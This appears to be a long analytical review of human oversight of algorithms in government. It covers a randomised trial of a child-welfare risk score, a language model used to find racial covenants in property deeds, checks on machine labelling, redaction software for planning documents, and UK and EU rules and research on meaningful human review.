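The trial ran from November 2020 to March 2022 and covered 4,681 children named in 2,832 reports. A computer assigned each household to the score group or the control group when it first appeared in a report. Households stayed in the same group if they were reported again, as 42% of the children were during the trial. Without that rule, many control families would have received a score at their second or third report, and the groups would gradually have become alike.

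Teams could ignore the score, but they recorded it in their notes for at least 73% of the children in the score group. Grimon and Mills compare all the children in the two groups, whether or not the team looked at the score, because the cases where teams chose to look may have differed from the rest.

A software error overwrote the random group assignments of 238 children, whom the analysis leaves out. The attempted repair moved another 80 children from the control group to the score group. It also assigned siblings with no listed mother one by one, then put the whole family in the score group if any sibling was assigned to it. Three such siblings had only a one-in-eight chance of being controls. The analysis corrects for this by accounting for the number of siblings.

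### What happened to the children

The researchers used hospital records from the whole state, starting 30 days after each report so as to leave out treatment that an investigation might itself prompt. They counted six kinds of visit that earlier research had linked to maltreatment:

| Visits per child | Control group | Change with score | Percentage change | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High priority | 0.543 | −0.069 | −13% | 0.11 |
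| Injury | 0.166 | −0.034 | −21% | 0.07 |
| Avoidable emergency | 0.137 | −0.016 | −12% | 0.34 |
| Drugs or alcohol | 0.079 | −0.034 | −44% | 0.06 |
| Confirmed maltreatment | 0.012 | −0.002 | −16% | 0.59 |
| Assault or self-harm | 0.015 | −0.005 | −34% | 0.14 |

The *p*-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the score had no effect. Researchers conventionally call a result significant if its *p*-value is below 0.05. All six kinds of visit became less common, but none of the changes is significant on its own. For injuries, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 43% fewer visits to 2% more. An earlier draft, Grimon and Mills' *Better Together?* (2025), reported a 29% fall in injury visits.

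Combining the six measures gives a somewhat firmer result. The researchers rescaled each count so that the control group had a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, averaged the six, and rescaled the average in the same way. This "harm index" was 0.050 standard deviations lower in the score group (95% confidence interval roughly 0.001 to 0.099, *p* = 0.046). By comparison, children whom the county placed in foster care during the trial had an index 0.46 higher than other children.

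The researchers chose the six measures in advance, but not the way to combine them. Their entry in the AEA RCT Registry, a public register of trial plans, also lists the length of the teams' notes, the time per decision and the rate of investigation as primary outcomes. With this many outcomes, a result that only just passes the significance threshold is weaker evidence than it would be with one. Four other ways of combining the hospital measures give *p*-values between 0.045 and 0.10. The effect is probably real, but its size is very uncertain.

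A few children probably account for much of the difference in harm between the groups. About 47 children make up the top 1% of the harm index, and the median child among them had a high-priority hospital visit every three months. Roughly 31 of them were in the control group (1.5% of that group) and 16 were in the score group (0.6%). This is the strongest statistical result on harm (*p* = 0.004), though the researchers had not registered the test in advance.

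If the result is right, the tool was cheap. It cost about $280,000 over two years. Grimon and Mills use a low estimate of $62,500 in public costs for each maltreated child, so preventing the maltreatment of five children would cover the tool's cost. They estimate that the tool prevented about 20 cases, but some of those children may have suffered maltreatment before the trial.

### Gaps between groups of children

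In the control group, Black, Hispanic and low-income children came to more harm than others, and girls came to more harm than boys. The score appears to have narrowed all four gaps:

| Group | Gap in harm index without score | Change in gap | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black children | 0.38 | −62% | 0.55 |
| Hispanic children | 0.18 | −82% | 0.16 |
| Girls | 0.09 | −80% | 0.10 |
| Families receiving food stamps | 0.11 | −55% | 0.17 |

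None of these changes is significant. Earlier drafts reported a highly significant result for the four together, but the researchers have since traced it to a software error. They now add a Bayesian calculation, which starts by treating any change from −200% to +200% as equally likely and then updates on the data. It suggests that wider gaps are unlikely for girls, Hispanic children and low-income children, but it gives little information about Black children because the data included only 170 of them.

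There is somewhat better evidence that the score changed which Black children the teams investigated. Among children with below-median scores, the regression results imply that teams without the score investigated about 69% of Black children and 27% of others. With the score, the figures were 32% and 30%. But some groups in this comparison had as few as 23 children. The researchers' preregistered test, which uses the full scale from 1 to 20, also points to a smaller gap, but the result is not statistically significant.

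### How the score could help without anyone following it

Teams investigated roughly the same share of children at each score, whether or not they could see the score. If seeing it helped, it must have changed which children they chose among those with similar scores.

To test this, Grimon and Mills looked at the children whom teams decided not to investigate. The score group and the control group started with the same risks on average because assignment was random, and no investigation affected these children's later outcomes. The children's harm index was 0.060 lower in the score group, just short of statistical significance. This suggests that teams with the score were better at recognising which children were safe.

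If the 70% of children who were not investigated were 0.060 safer, the 30% who were investigated must have been at greater risk by about 0.14, because the two differences have to balance. Yet the investigated children came to no more harm than those in the control group, so the investigations must have prevented a good deal of harm. Investigators also found injuries on about 11% of the children they visited from the score group, compared with 6% from the control group, a significant difference. The investigators did not normally see the score.

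The researchers' explanation is that the score made the team's own judgement less noisy. Let *r* be a child's real risk and *m* the team's impression of it, which equals *r* plus an error *ε*. The best estimate combines the team's impression with the average risk of all children, *α*:

estimate = (1 − *γ*)*α* + *γm*, where *γ* = Var(*r*) / (Var(*r*) + Var(*ε*))

Var is the variance, a measure of spread. If real risk and error have the same variance, *γ* is 0.5, and the team should go only halfway from the average to its own impression. If the variance of the error halves, *γ* rises to 0.67 and the average squared error of the estimate falls by a third. A score might reduce the error by summarising a long file, which would leave the team more attention for the allegation. This explanation assumes that the score does reduce the error.

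The evidence on attention comes from the notes teams typed during their discussions. The researchers used a program that sorts texts by meaning to find 131 topics in the notes on about 11,000 reports. They then tested whether the topics in a note could predict if the team had the score. The predictions were only slightly better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.55.

They also counted words that the score might have brought to mind. Words about siblings or custody appeared in the notes for 59% of control children, and the share was 4.1 percentage points higher with the score (*p* = 0.059). Words about timing, such as "new", "prior" and "immediate", appeared for 65% of control children, and the share was 4.3 points higher with the score (*p* = 0.039). These changes fit the explanation, but the researchers chose the word lists themselves, and a team that wrote "high score because of prior reports"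 would add to the count even if it had thought no harder about the child.

The benefits were concentrated in complex cases, which the researchers identified in three ways:

| Sign of a complex case | Share of children | Change in harm index, other cases | Change in harm index, complex cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notes express uncertainty | 52% | 0.001 | −0.096 |
| Discussion of 15 minutes or more | 27% | −0.008 | −0.106 |
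| Relevant hospital visit in past 180 days | 16% | −0.001 | −0.315 |

One would expect this if the score saved social workers effort where they had little to spare. But children in complex cases also came to more harm without the score, so they had more to gain from any improvement.

The score might instead have worked by reminding workers to check the family's history, regardless of the number shown. For 11% of children in the score group, workers tried to look up the score but could not find it, and these children did no better than the control group. This is slight evidence against the reminder explanation, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a benefit as large as the trial's average.

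### Whether the score alone would have done better

The trial never used the score alone to decide whom to investigate, so the claim that social workers with the score did better than the score alone would have is based on modelling.

Grimon and Mills first estimate what would have happened if the county had handed the whole decision to the score:

1. They rank the children in the control group by score.
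2. They assume that the county would investigate the top 30%, the same share as the teams did.
3. They compare each of these decisions with what the team really decided, which gives the four combinations below.
4. They fill in the harm for each combination, average it over all the children and compare the result with the score group.

| | Score would investigate | Score would not investigate |
|---|---|---|
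| **Team investigated** | Harm as observed | Harm as observed, assuming that the investigation had made no difference |
| **Team did not investigate** | Harm as observed, minus an assumed benefit *R* | Harm as observed |

For the top-right cell, the researchers assume that nobody would suffer if the county cancelled those investigations, which favours the score. In the bottom-left cell, nobody knows how much an investigation would have helped, so the researchers try a range of values for *R*. If *R* is 0.5, a child with an index of 0.8 is given an index of 0.3. A child with no hospital visits is already at the minimum and stays there.

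For values of *R* up to 1, teams with the score did better than the score alone, but not significantly. For larger values, the two did about equally well. Subtracting the same *R* from every child's harm is questionable when harm is so uneven. With an *R* of 0.5, a child whose harm was ten standard deviations above the mean would still be nine and a half above it. If investigations instead halved each child's harm, the score alone could look better, because high-scoring children tend to come to more harm.

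The other estimate concerns whether teams should have followed the score a little more, for instance by investigating every child who scored 20. Among control children who scored 20 and whom teams did not investigate, the harm index was almost 0.6 above the average. A rule requiring these investigations might have prevented much of that harm. In the score group, the corresponding figure was only 0.1. Teams that saw the score already seemed to be finding the endangered children among those who scored 20, so the rule would have added little. The difference between the groups is again just short of significance (*p* = 0.07).

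The researchers can be more confident about which children would have been investigated if teams had followed the score, because working that out doesn't require guessing the benefits. At the same overall rate of investigation, following the score would have meant investigating significantly more Hispanic and low-income children than teams did without it. It is harder to say whether that would have been unfair, since these children also came to more harm in the control group.

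Together, the estimates give little support for handing decisions to this score, but they don't rule out that another model could do better. The same method suggests that choosing to investigate the 30% of children who later came to the most harm would beat the choices of teams with the score, provided an investigation lowers the index by more than 0.5. Nobody can identify those children in advance, but a model that could read the allegation might come closer.

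### Group review and other local conditions

More agencies may soon have to decide whether to buy such a tool. The US health department is offering states $6 million to pilot predictive analytics in child welfare, according to Route Fifty's *HHS wants states to use more predictive analytics in child welfare* (2026). The Colorado result may depend on conditions those states would not reproduce.

One of these conditions is that a team made each decision. A worker who wanted to dismiss a high score had to persuade the rest of the team, any of whom might know something about the family. A person deciding alone can act on a hunch without explaining it. But discussion can also lead a team to a wrong decision, and the trial did not include workers deciding alone. Most teams had four to six members. Larger teams seemed to narrow some gaps between groups of children more than smaller teams did, but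 they did not clearly reduce harm more. The county also did not assign team sizes at random.

It may have been just as important that workers had the allegation and the model did not. Workers therefore always had something to add, which fits the pooled experiments on human–AI teams, where people helped most at tasks they did better than the AI. They also had a reason to keep reading the files themselves, a habit that probably protected families when Allegheny County's scores were faulty.

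A similar tool in nearby Douglas County had much less visible influence. The county tested it in a year-long randomised trial that began in February 2019, according to the Centre for Social Data Analytics' *Douglas County Decision Aid*. Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, analysed transcripts of teams discussing 207 reports there, some with a score and some without. They found only two cases in which a high score changed the decision.

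Workers in Douglas County welcomed scores that matched their own judgment and ignored those in the middle of the range. One worker called a score of 12 "a very neutral number". When a score conflicted with the team's view, workers usually found reasons to discount it. These reasons were often sound, for instance that the model could not take account of a recent divorce. But some workers wrongly assumed that the model used parents' criminal records.

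When teams saw the score may explain part of the difference between the two counties. Douglas County told its teams to look at the score after their initial discussion and assessment, so they could only use it to check a view they had already formed. In the trial by Grimon and Mills, a worker looked up the score after someone read out the allegation but before the team deliberated, so it could still influence the discussion. A county could test this explanation at little expense by randomly varying when teams see the score.

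The trial most like Colorado's took place in Northampton County, Pennsylvania, where supervisors received a score for some of 4,752 referrals, chosen at random. In *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo (2026) report fewer later referrals for maltreatment and no sign of wider racial disparities. This supports the idea that a score can help people protect children. But the score seems to have worked differently in Northampton, because the children with the highest scores received more services and foster placements. In Colorado they did not, and the score had no clear effect on later referrals.

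The Colorado county was also unusual in some ways. Its population is 92% white, its incomes are above the national average, and it investigates a smaller share of reports than most agencies do. Its workers often used the score even though they didn't have to. A county that imposed a score on reluctant staff might benefit less from it.

One strength of hospital records as an outcome measure is that doctors had no part in the teams' decisions. But they miss neglect that never sends a child to hospital, and they include broken arms from ordinary falls. Visits with a confirmed maltreatment code were the most direct measure, but they were too rare to show whether maltreatment itself had fallen.

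It is also unclear how long the benefit lasts. In *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*, Haim and Vaithianathan (2026) studied a large western county where a technical limit meant that teams could see scores in the morning but not in the afternoon. In about 130,000 records from 2020 to 2023, access to the score made teams slightly less likely to investigate low-risk families, but the effect occurred mainly in the early months and then faded. Vaithianathan also led the development of the tool used in the Colorado trial.

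The Colorado results do not rule out similar fading. Harm fell by similar amounts in each of the first three quarters of children to enter the sample, but not in the last quarter. Those last children had only a few months of hospital records, which may be why no benefit appeared. A longer follow-up would only partly settle the question, because the county made the score available for all families once the trial ended.

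## Public documents: staff checking what a language model finds

Unlike the Colorado teams, who could not check a risk score on the day they saw it, a county clerk can read a sentence the model has highlighted in a property deed and know within seconds whether the model was right. Santa Clara County, California, relied on this kind of check when it searched for racial covenants, clauses that barred people of certain races from buying or living in a property.

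The US Supreme Court made racially restrictive covenants unenforceable in 1948 and the Fair Housing Act outlawed them in 1968, but they remain in old property deeds. Since 2021 California has required every county to find and redact them. Santa Clara County has 24 million property records on 84 million pages. In late 2022 two employees read 89,000 pages and found about 400 covenants. At a page a minute, one person reading nonstop would need about 160 years to read all 84 million.

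The county therefore worked with RegLab, a Stanford University group that helps governments use data. In *AI for Scaling Legal Reform*, Surani, Suzgun and colleagues (2025) describe searching 5.2 million pages from before 1980, or roughly two million deeds at an average of 2.5 pages each.

### Training the model

The team labelled 3,801 pages, of which 79% contained a covenant. It chose the first 3,000 because they included words such as "Mongolian" or "Asiatic", and a data-labelling company marked the covenants in them. After training a first model, the team checked every page the model flagged and a sample of the rest, then added these labels to the training data. Some pages came from counties in Texas, Ohio and Pennsylvania, to expose the model to different wording.

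The team started from Mistral 7B, a small language model that anyone can download, and fine-tuned it, which means continuing its training on examples of one task. It used 80% of the labelled pages for this and kept 739 for testing:

| Method | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword search | 91.3% | 97.1% |
| Keyword search allowing for misspellings | 99.2% | 89.8% |
| GPT-3.5, instructions only | 99.3% | 77.1% |
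| GPT-3.5, with two examples | 92.6% | 96.1% |
| Fine-tuned Mistral 7B | 100% | 99.4% |

GPT-3.5 was a cheap commercial model even then, so these figures don't show that a county would still need to fine-tune a model today.

Running the fine-tuned model on every page took six days and cost $258, compared with an estimated $13,634 for GPT-3.5 with examples and $1.4 million for minimum-wage staff. The $258 seems to exclude converting the scanned pages to text, which took 215 hours on four processors. If the six days used one such processor, the conversion would add about $1,500 at the same hourly price. Labelling and the researchers' time would add much more, but the search was still very cheap.

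### What the test pages left out

About seven in ten test pages contained a covenant, compared with fewer than two in 1,000 in the whole collection, so precision looks better in the test than it would be in practice. The keyword search that allowed for misspellings wrongly flagged 2.2% of the test pages without a covenant, or about five pages. At the same rate, it would wrongly flag about 114,000 pages in the full collection, where the fine-tuned model found covenants in only about 7,500 deeds. The real rate was probably lower, because the team had deliberately included pages in the test that confused earlier models. The fine-tuned model wrongly flagged none of the roughly 220 test pages without covenants, but a sample that small could not rule out tens of thousands of false alarms in the full collection.

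The team checked again after the full search and found a new kind of mistake. The model had flagged some deeds from the 1970s as racial covenants when they actually prohibited racial discrimination, because its training data contained nothing similar. The team dropped flags with a confidence score below 75% and any clause containing the words "fair housing". It then read a random sample of 200 of the remaining flagged pages and found two false alarms, for an estimated precision of about 99% (95% confidence interval 96.4% to 99.7%).

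Recall is much less certain. The team had found most of its examples by searching for racial terms or by using an earlier model, so the test would have included few covenants that both methods miss. In 1927, for instance, Michigan's Supreme Court accepted that a covenant against people "injurious to the locality" excluded African Americans, although the covenant never mentioned race. The 99.4% is the recall for covenants that were fairly easy to find. The test favored keyword search even more, since keywords had selected most of the pages.

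Stanford RegLab's *Frequently Asked Questions* offers the model free to other jurisdictions. The 1970s false alarms show that those jurisdictions would need to test it on their own deeds.

### How the county reviews a flagged deed

The software draws a box around the suspect clause on the image of the page. Staff in the recorder's office check the clause and send it to the county's lawyers, who must approve every redaction. The county keeps the original wording in a separate historical record. By the time of the paper, lawyers had confirmed more than 4,500 covenants. *AI used to uncover racial covenants in Santa Clara County property records* quotes Genevieve Singh, one of the two employees who had been reading deeds by hand, as saying "now we can just do quality control".

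Staff can easily check what the model finds because the evidence is on the page, and two people who read "no persons not of the Caucasian race" will nearly always agree on what it means. Checking was harder in Flint, where it meant digging a hole, and in Savannah, where two officials could reasonably disagree about whether a property was abandoned.

Other document tools can make checking easier in the same way. *Traceable by Design* (2026) describes a tool for the European Commission's public consultations, tested on 4,325 responses about online consumer protection. It attaches a verbatim quote to every point it extracts, so an official can confirm that a respondent made the point. The quotes don't help the official find points the tool left out.

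### What reviewing only flagged pages misses

Suppose, to keep the arithmetic simple, that Santa Clara's model flagged 7,500 single pages and 1% were false alarms. Staff who read all of them would remove 75 pages and confirm 7,425 covenants. How many covenants remain undiscovered depends on the model's recall:

| Model's recall | Covenants confirmed | False alarms removed | Covenants missed |
|---|---|---|---|
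| 99.4% | 7,425 | 75 | 45 |
| 90% | 7,425 | 75 | 825 |
| 75% | 7,425 | 75 | 2,475 |

The reviewers' work would look the same in all three cases. They would raise precision from 99% to 100% without changing recall, and they could not tell from the flagged pages which case they were in.

To find out, someone has to read a random sample of the unflagged pages. The sample needs to be large because missed covenants are rare. If staff read *n* pages and find none, they can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/*n*. If they found none in 1,000 pages, there could still be about 15,600 missed covenants among the 5.19 million unflagged pages, and recall could be as low as 32%. Finding none in 20,000 pages would lower the limit to about 780, and recall would be at least 90%. Reading 20,000 pages would take about 330 hours, but the two employees had already read more than four times as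 many pages.

The county could save time by sampling more heavily where misses are likely, such as pages with poor scans or scores just below the threshold. If there were 50,000 such pages and a random sample of 2,000 contained ten covenants, the county would estimate 250 missed covenants in that group. It would still need a smaller sample from the other pages. The 89,000 pages that staff had read by hand would also make a good test, provided the model had not trained on them. The county could count how many of the roughly 400 known covenants the model flags, though this would not reveal any that staff had also missed.

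Mapping Prejudice, a University of Minnesota project, shows how easily this gap can affect later models. Its volunteers read deeds that a keyword filter has flagged. *Augmenting Human-Centered Racial Covenant Detection and Georeferencing with Plug-and-Play NLP Pipelines* (Pyo, Jiao and colleagues, 2025) tested a replacement for the filter. The test had to assume that the old filter had found every covenant, although the paper acknowledges that it had missed an unknown number. Under that assumption, the new model's recall was 89%, and its precision was 93%, compared with the old filter's precision of 59%.

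These figures imply that 590 of every 1,000 pages the old filter flagged contained a covenant. The new model would pass about 560 of those 1,000 pages to volunteers and discard the rest, including about 65 that contained a covenant. Volunteers would read far fewer irrelevant deeds, but nobody would see those 65 covenants unless the project also sampled the discarded pages.

### Brazil: six months with unchecked machine labels

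Brasil Participativo, the Brazilian government's online platform for public participation, has received more than 42,000 policy proposals from citizens. Staff can formally assess few beyond the most popular, so the platform's developers wanted a classifier to sort proposals into 36 topics. Experts had little time to label examples. *From Pre-labeling to Production* (Ferreira and Rocha, 2025) reports that the team used a small language model, Gemma 3 12B, to label 8,150 proposals for training and 2,036 for testing. The labeling took about 95 minutes in April 2025.

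The team used these labels for about six months before anyone checked them systematically. In October, three experts each labelled the same 200 proposals without seeing the machine's answers. At least two of them agreed on 159 proposals, and the machine's label matched the label they agreed on for only 80 of these, or 50%.

Some of the proposals were hard to classify, but that does not fully explain the machine's disagreement with the experts. Two of the experts agreed closely, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.81, while the third had a kappa of only about 0.3 with each of them. The paper also reports an overall kappa of 0.65 for the three experts, which is hard to reconcile with these separate figures. The machine's kappa with the experts' majority label was 0.48. The close agreement between two experts suggests that people could apply the categories consistently, though the third expert's labels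 indicate that the instructions may have been open to another reading.

The unchecked labels also make the platform's later results hard to interpret. The best classifier trained on them matched 67% of the test labels, but the language model had produced those labels too. If the language model's labels match the experts' half the time, the classifier's could match the experts' on anywhere from 17% to 84% of proposals. The best classifier had also trained on extra proposals written by the same language model, so its lead of half a percentage point may only mean that it imitated that model slightly better.

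The experts were right to label the proposals without seeing the machine's answers. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, tested the effect of showing people a model's labels first. They had 410 online workers label quotes from community conversations, including a series about vaccines that New York City's health department helped organise. For the New York quotes, 40% of GPT-4's labels were also chosen by a majority of workers who had not seen them. When other workers saw GPT-4's labels first, the figure rose to between 81% and 87%. Workers who saw the labels were no faster, though they may have spent part of the extra time answering a question about whether the suggestions were helpful.

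The suggestions also made GPT-4 look much more accurate. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.47 when measured against labels from people who worked alone and 0.79 against labels from people who saw its suggestions. The suggestions could have changed what the city learned, too. Workers without suggestions found four quotes in which people based their vaccine decision on data, while workers with suggestions found 19. Experts might be less swayed by suggestions than online workers are, but an agency that wants to test a model should still hide its answers from the people labelling the test set.

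### Planning officers who confirm every suggestion

British planning authorities must publish the documents in each planning application but protect the personal information in them. Officers therefore spend a lot of time blacking out names, signatures and telephone numbers. *Automating Document Intelligence in Statutory City Planning* (Malmqvist and Barber, 2026) describes software that finds these details using language models that can read images. The software also fills in each document's title and date, and looks for features such as a north arrow on a site plan.

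The officer remains the main decision-maker. The software lists each suspected piece of personal information with a confidence score, and removes only what the officer confirms, however high the score. The developers call this "AI-in-the-loop", in contrast to systems that act alone and refer only difficult cases to a person.

In a controlled test on 440 documents from two authorities, the software cut the median time per document from 65 to 35 seconds. Officers accepted 92% of its suggestions. It found 99% of email addresses, 97% of names, 94% of postal addresses and 92% of signatures. An older method, tested on some of the same documents, found 90% of names and 85% of addresses. The software's developers reported these results. One of them works for the company whose planning system includes the software. A live pilot began at four authorities in autumn 2025, but none of these figures come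 from it.

The acceptance rate is a poor measure of safety, since an officer who clicked "accept" every time would score 100%. The more serious risk is that the software misses a personal detail, such as a signature, and never lists it for the officer to check. Suppose a document has three personal details and the software misses each with a probability of 4%. If the officer checked only the list, about one document in nine would still contain at least one of them. To prevent this, the officer has to read the page as well, which could use up much of the 30 seconds saved. The pilot could measure how often details are missed by having a second officer read a random sample of documents that are ready for publication.

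### Whether language models can replace expert labellers

Recent language models label many texts about as consistently as careful people do. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) took yes-or-no questions from 14 political science studies, such as whether a text concerned taxes, and had 13 models and three people label 100 texts for each question. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which resembles kappa but works for any number of labellers. On the seven questions where people agreed more with each other, their alpha was 0.61, and all but one of the models had an alpha with them between 0.47 and 0.64. On the other seven, the people's alpha was 0.28, and the same models' alphas with them were between 0.29 and 0.44.

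The exception was an untuned version of Mistral 7B, the model that did very well in Santa Clara. Tuning on a few thousand labelled pages seems to have made a weak model excellent at one narrow task. Gemma 3 12B, which disagreed with Brazil's experts half the time, was among the models that did about as well as people. Choosing between 36 topics is harder than answering yes or no, so a model's results on one task are a poor guide to how it will do on another.

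The three people were the researchers themselves, doctoral students who had no special training for each question. The study therefore shows that models can match careful readers, but not that they can match a housing inspector or a county lawyer. Better instructions helped both the people and most of the newer models. When the researchers rewrote the definitions for one question, agreement among the three rose from 0.27 to 0.64.

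Comparisons with specialists are less favourable. In *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree*, He, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had language models label the teaching strategies in transcripts of tutoring sessions. The models matched experts' labels 57.8% of the time when they used written instructions that two experts had refined over six months. The researchers then tried a quicker method, in which six models labelled 6,595 remarks using an early draft of the instructions. Experts labelled some of the remarks on which the models disagreed most and explained their reasons. A language model used these explanations to revise the draft, and accuracy rose to 64.9%.

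The experts spent only a few hours on this method, but they already knew the task well, and a new team might need longer. Even in the better result, more than a third of the labels were wrong by the experts' standard. Automatic methods that revised the draft without expert input made it worse.

Easier tests produce much higher scores. In Haman (2026), *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Coders?*, the best cheap models reached 97% to 99% agreement on social media posts about research, for a few dollars per 50,000 posts. Other language models had written the posts, and Haman kept only those on which three leading models all agreed. That removed most of the borderline cases for which an agency would want an expert.

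A language model can do most of the labelling when the answer is clear from the text, as it is for an explicit racial covenant. When the answer depends on an agency's own standard, the agency needs its experts to define that standard and test whether the model follows it. The experts should label a random sample to measure the model's accuracy. To improve the model's instructions, they should also label a separate set of cases on which several models disagree.

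## Laws that require human review, and the research behind them

British planning officers confirm every redaction because developers designed the software to require it. But when a model helps decide whether someone gets a benefit or goes to jail, the law often requires an official to take part. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2022) surveyed 41 policies on this kind of review. He concluded that people mostly cannot do what the policies require, and that the policies make poor algorithms look safer than they are.

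### What the 41 policies require

Green searched recent bills and laws on AI and privacy, academic papers and news stories. He also looked for documents about risk scores in American criminal courts and Allegheny County's child-welfare score, both of which are controversial. He kept all 41 documents that discussed how people should use or oversee government algorithms. Of these, 23 were proposed or enacted laws, eight were official guidance and ten concerned the court and child-welfare scores.

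| Main requirement | Documents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No significant decision "solely" by machine | 20 | The EU's data-protection law, the GDPR |
| Staff keep the discretion to depart from the output | 14 | Canada's directive: a person makes the final decision in high-impact federal cases |
| Human input must be "meaningful" | 7 | Washington State's 2020 law on facial recognition |

The counts don't show how common each requirement is worldwide, because the survey was not a random sample and 10 of the 14 documents about discretion concern the American tools.

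A ban on "solely" automated decisions is the easiest of these rules to evade because, read literally, it no longer applies once a clerk clicks "approve" on each refusal. Twelve of these laws also let people request a human review after an automated decision, but this relies on requests from people whom the decision has already harmed and who may not know they have this right.

Rules that require "meaningful" human input are meant to close this loophole. Green found no precise definition of "meaningful" in these rules, but three expectations recur: the reviewer should be able to overrule the algorithm, understand how it works, and consider all the relevant information rather than rely on the score.

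### The rules in December 2026

Under the UK's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The new rules took full effect on 5 February 2026. Erskine-Fox explains in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* that they generally allow solely automated decisions, subject to safeguards, whereas the old rules banned them with narrow exceptions. If a solely automated decision has a legal or similarly significant effect on someone, Article 22C requires the organisation to tell them about it and let them put their case, obtain human intervention and contest the decision. Tighter limits apply to decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records.

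The test is weaker for the intelligence services. Their decisions do not count as "entirely automated" if the process gives a person an opportunity to accept, reject or influence the outcome, even if no one uses it.

Elsewhere, a resident's rights depend on whether an official took a meaningful part in the decision. If a council's model refuses a housing claim by itself, the claimant can demand a human review under Article 22C. If an officer reads the file and makes the decision, Article 22C doesn't apply, although the claimant may have other routes of appeal. The claimant is worst off when an officer approves 200 refusals an hour without opening a file and the council insists that the officer's part was meaningful. The claimant then gets no real review, and the council will also deny them the right to ask for one.

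The ICO, the UK's data-protection regulator, has drafted guidance on where to draw this line. According to the law firm Stevens & Bolton, the draft requires a decision-maker with real authority who understands the basis of the output and can challenge or override it. The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026), another part of the draft, covers reviews that people request after an automated decision. The reviewer should have the original data, any new evidence the person supplies, training in the system's limits, and the power to change the outcome. The organisation normally has a month to respond. Spot checks by the organisation don't count, because the affected person must be able to start the review.

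According to a draft impact assessment published in May (ICO, 2026), organisations have so far applied the idea of meaningful involvement inconsistently. The regulator's guidance on automated decisions was still "forthcoming" in mid-November, when it published *AdTech 3.0* (ICO, 2026). Ministers can also decide what counts as meaningful by making regulations, subject to Parliament's approval.

The number of overrides cannot by itself show whether human review is working. Green notes that earlier European and British guidance treated constant agreement with an algorithm as a sign of rubber-stamping. The new British draft warns that if reviewers often change decisions, the system may be faulty. Both warnings are reasonable, but near-constant agreement can mean either a careless reviewer or a very good model.

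Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people in charge must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They should also stay aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name.

These duties do not apply yet. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the Act's high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for uses such as deciding who is eligible for public benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Until then, the GDPR's limits on solely automated decisions remain the main general rule for a European city.

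Washington State's law is much narrower. It covers facial recognition but not, for example, a welfare department's fraud score. State and local agencies may use facial recognition in certain cases, but only if high-impact decisions "are subject to meaningful human review".

### Whether officials defer to an algorithm

Green bases his claim that people cannot do this job on evidence of two opposite mistakes. Police in London believed a facial-recognition system's matches about three times as often as the matches were correct. American judges frequently overrode recommendations to release defendants, and so detained more people. The later bail study, in which nine judges in ten did worse than the algorithm, supports him on this second point. Warning officials against one mistake can encourage the other, since officials told not to trust the score may start to overrule it on hunches.

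Most of the research on automation bias comes from aviation and healthcare. *Human-AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision-Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2022) reports three experiments in the Netherlands that tested for it in government. Participants played members of a school board who had to end the contract of one of three new teachers. They saw a written assessment of each teacher from a personnel officer and a score from 1 to 10 that predicted her future performance. The two always conflicted, so the teacher with the lowest score never had the worst written assessment. The researchers randomly assigned participants to be told that the score came from either a machine-learning algorithm or consultants, and told both groups that it was 95% accurate.

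| Participants | Dismissed the lowest scorer, score from algorithm | Dismissed the lowest scorer, score from consultants |
|---|---|---|
| 605 citizens | 11.5% | 11.9% |
| 904 citizens | 10.8% | 9.5% |
| 1,345 civil servants | 4.8% | 8.6% |

Citizens treated the two sources alike. Civil servants followed the algorithm significantly less often than the consultants, which is the reverse of automation bias.

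However, the experiment made the conflict easy to see, because the score and the written assessment sat side by side in one small table. A caseworker with forty files has to look for the evidence against a score, and automation bias includes failing to look for it. About nine in ten participants also rejected a score they believed to be 95% accurate, and it is unclear whether they were right to, because the teachers were invented and there was no correct answer about whom the board should have kept.

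Alon-Barkat and Busuioc also tested for *selective adherence*, which means following advice more readily when it matches a stereotype. In the second and third experiments, half of the participants saw the lowest-scoring teacher with a common Moroccan surname, El Amrani, instead of a typical Dutch one. Among citizens of Dutch descent, 12.3% dismissed her, compared with 8.6% when her name was Dutch. The difference is statistically significant in the one-sided test the researchers had planned (*p* = 0.04), but not in an ordinary two-sided test (*p* = 0.08).

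Nearly all of that gap came from participants who thought consultants had produced the score. In that group, the share who dismissed the teacher rose from 6.2% to 12.9% when the teacher had a Moroccan name. Among participants who thought an algorithm had produced the score, it rose from 10.6% to 11.6%. The difference between the two groups could be due to chance, but the experiment found no evidence that an algorithm makes people more willing to act on a prejudice.

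Civil servants did the opposite, dismissing 5.0% of the teachers with the Moroccan name and 8.3% of those with a Dutch one. They took part in February 2021, weeks after the Dutch government resigned over the childcare benefits scandal. The tax authority had used nationality in an algorithm that picked claims for scrutiny, and had wrongly accused thousands of families of fraud. About a third of the civil servants mentioned the scandal when asked about government algorithms in the survey. The researchers suspect the scandal had made them alert to discrimination, in which case the result may not last.

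The scandal is stronger evidence than the experiment of what can go wrong even with human review. Tax employees manually checked the claims the algorithm flagged, but the Dutch data-protection authority found that both the automated selection and the officials' own investigations discriminated.

### Review compared with what?

Whether review helps depends on what it is compared with. Suppose inspectors alone classify 70% of parcels correctly, a model alone 80%, and inspectors who see the model's output 76%. Inspectors who see the output are then 6 percentage points more accurate than inspectors alone, but 4 points less accurate than the model alone.

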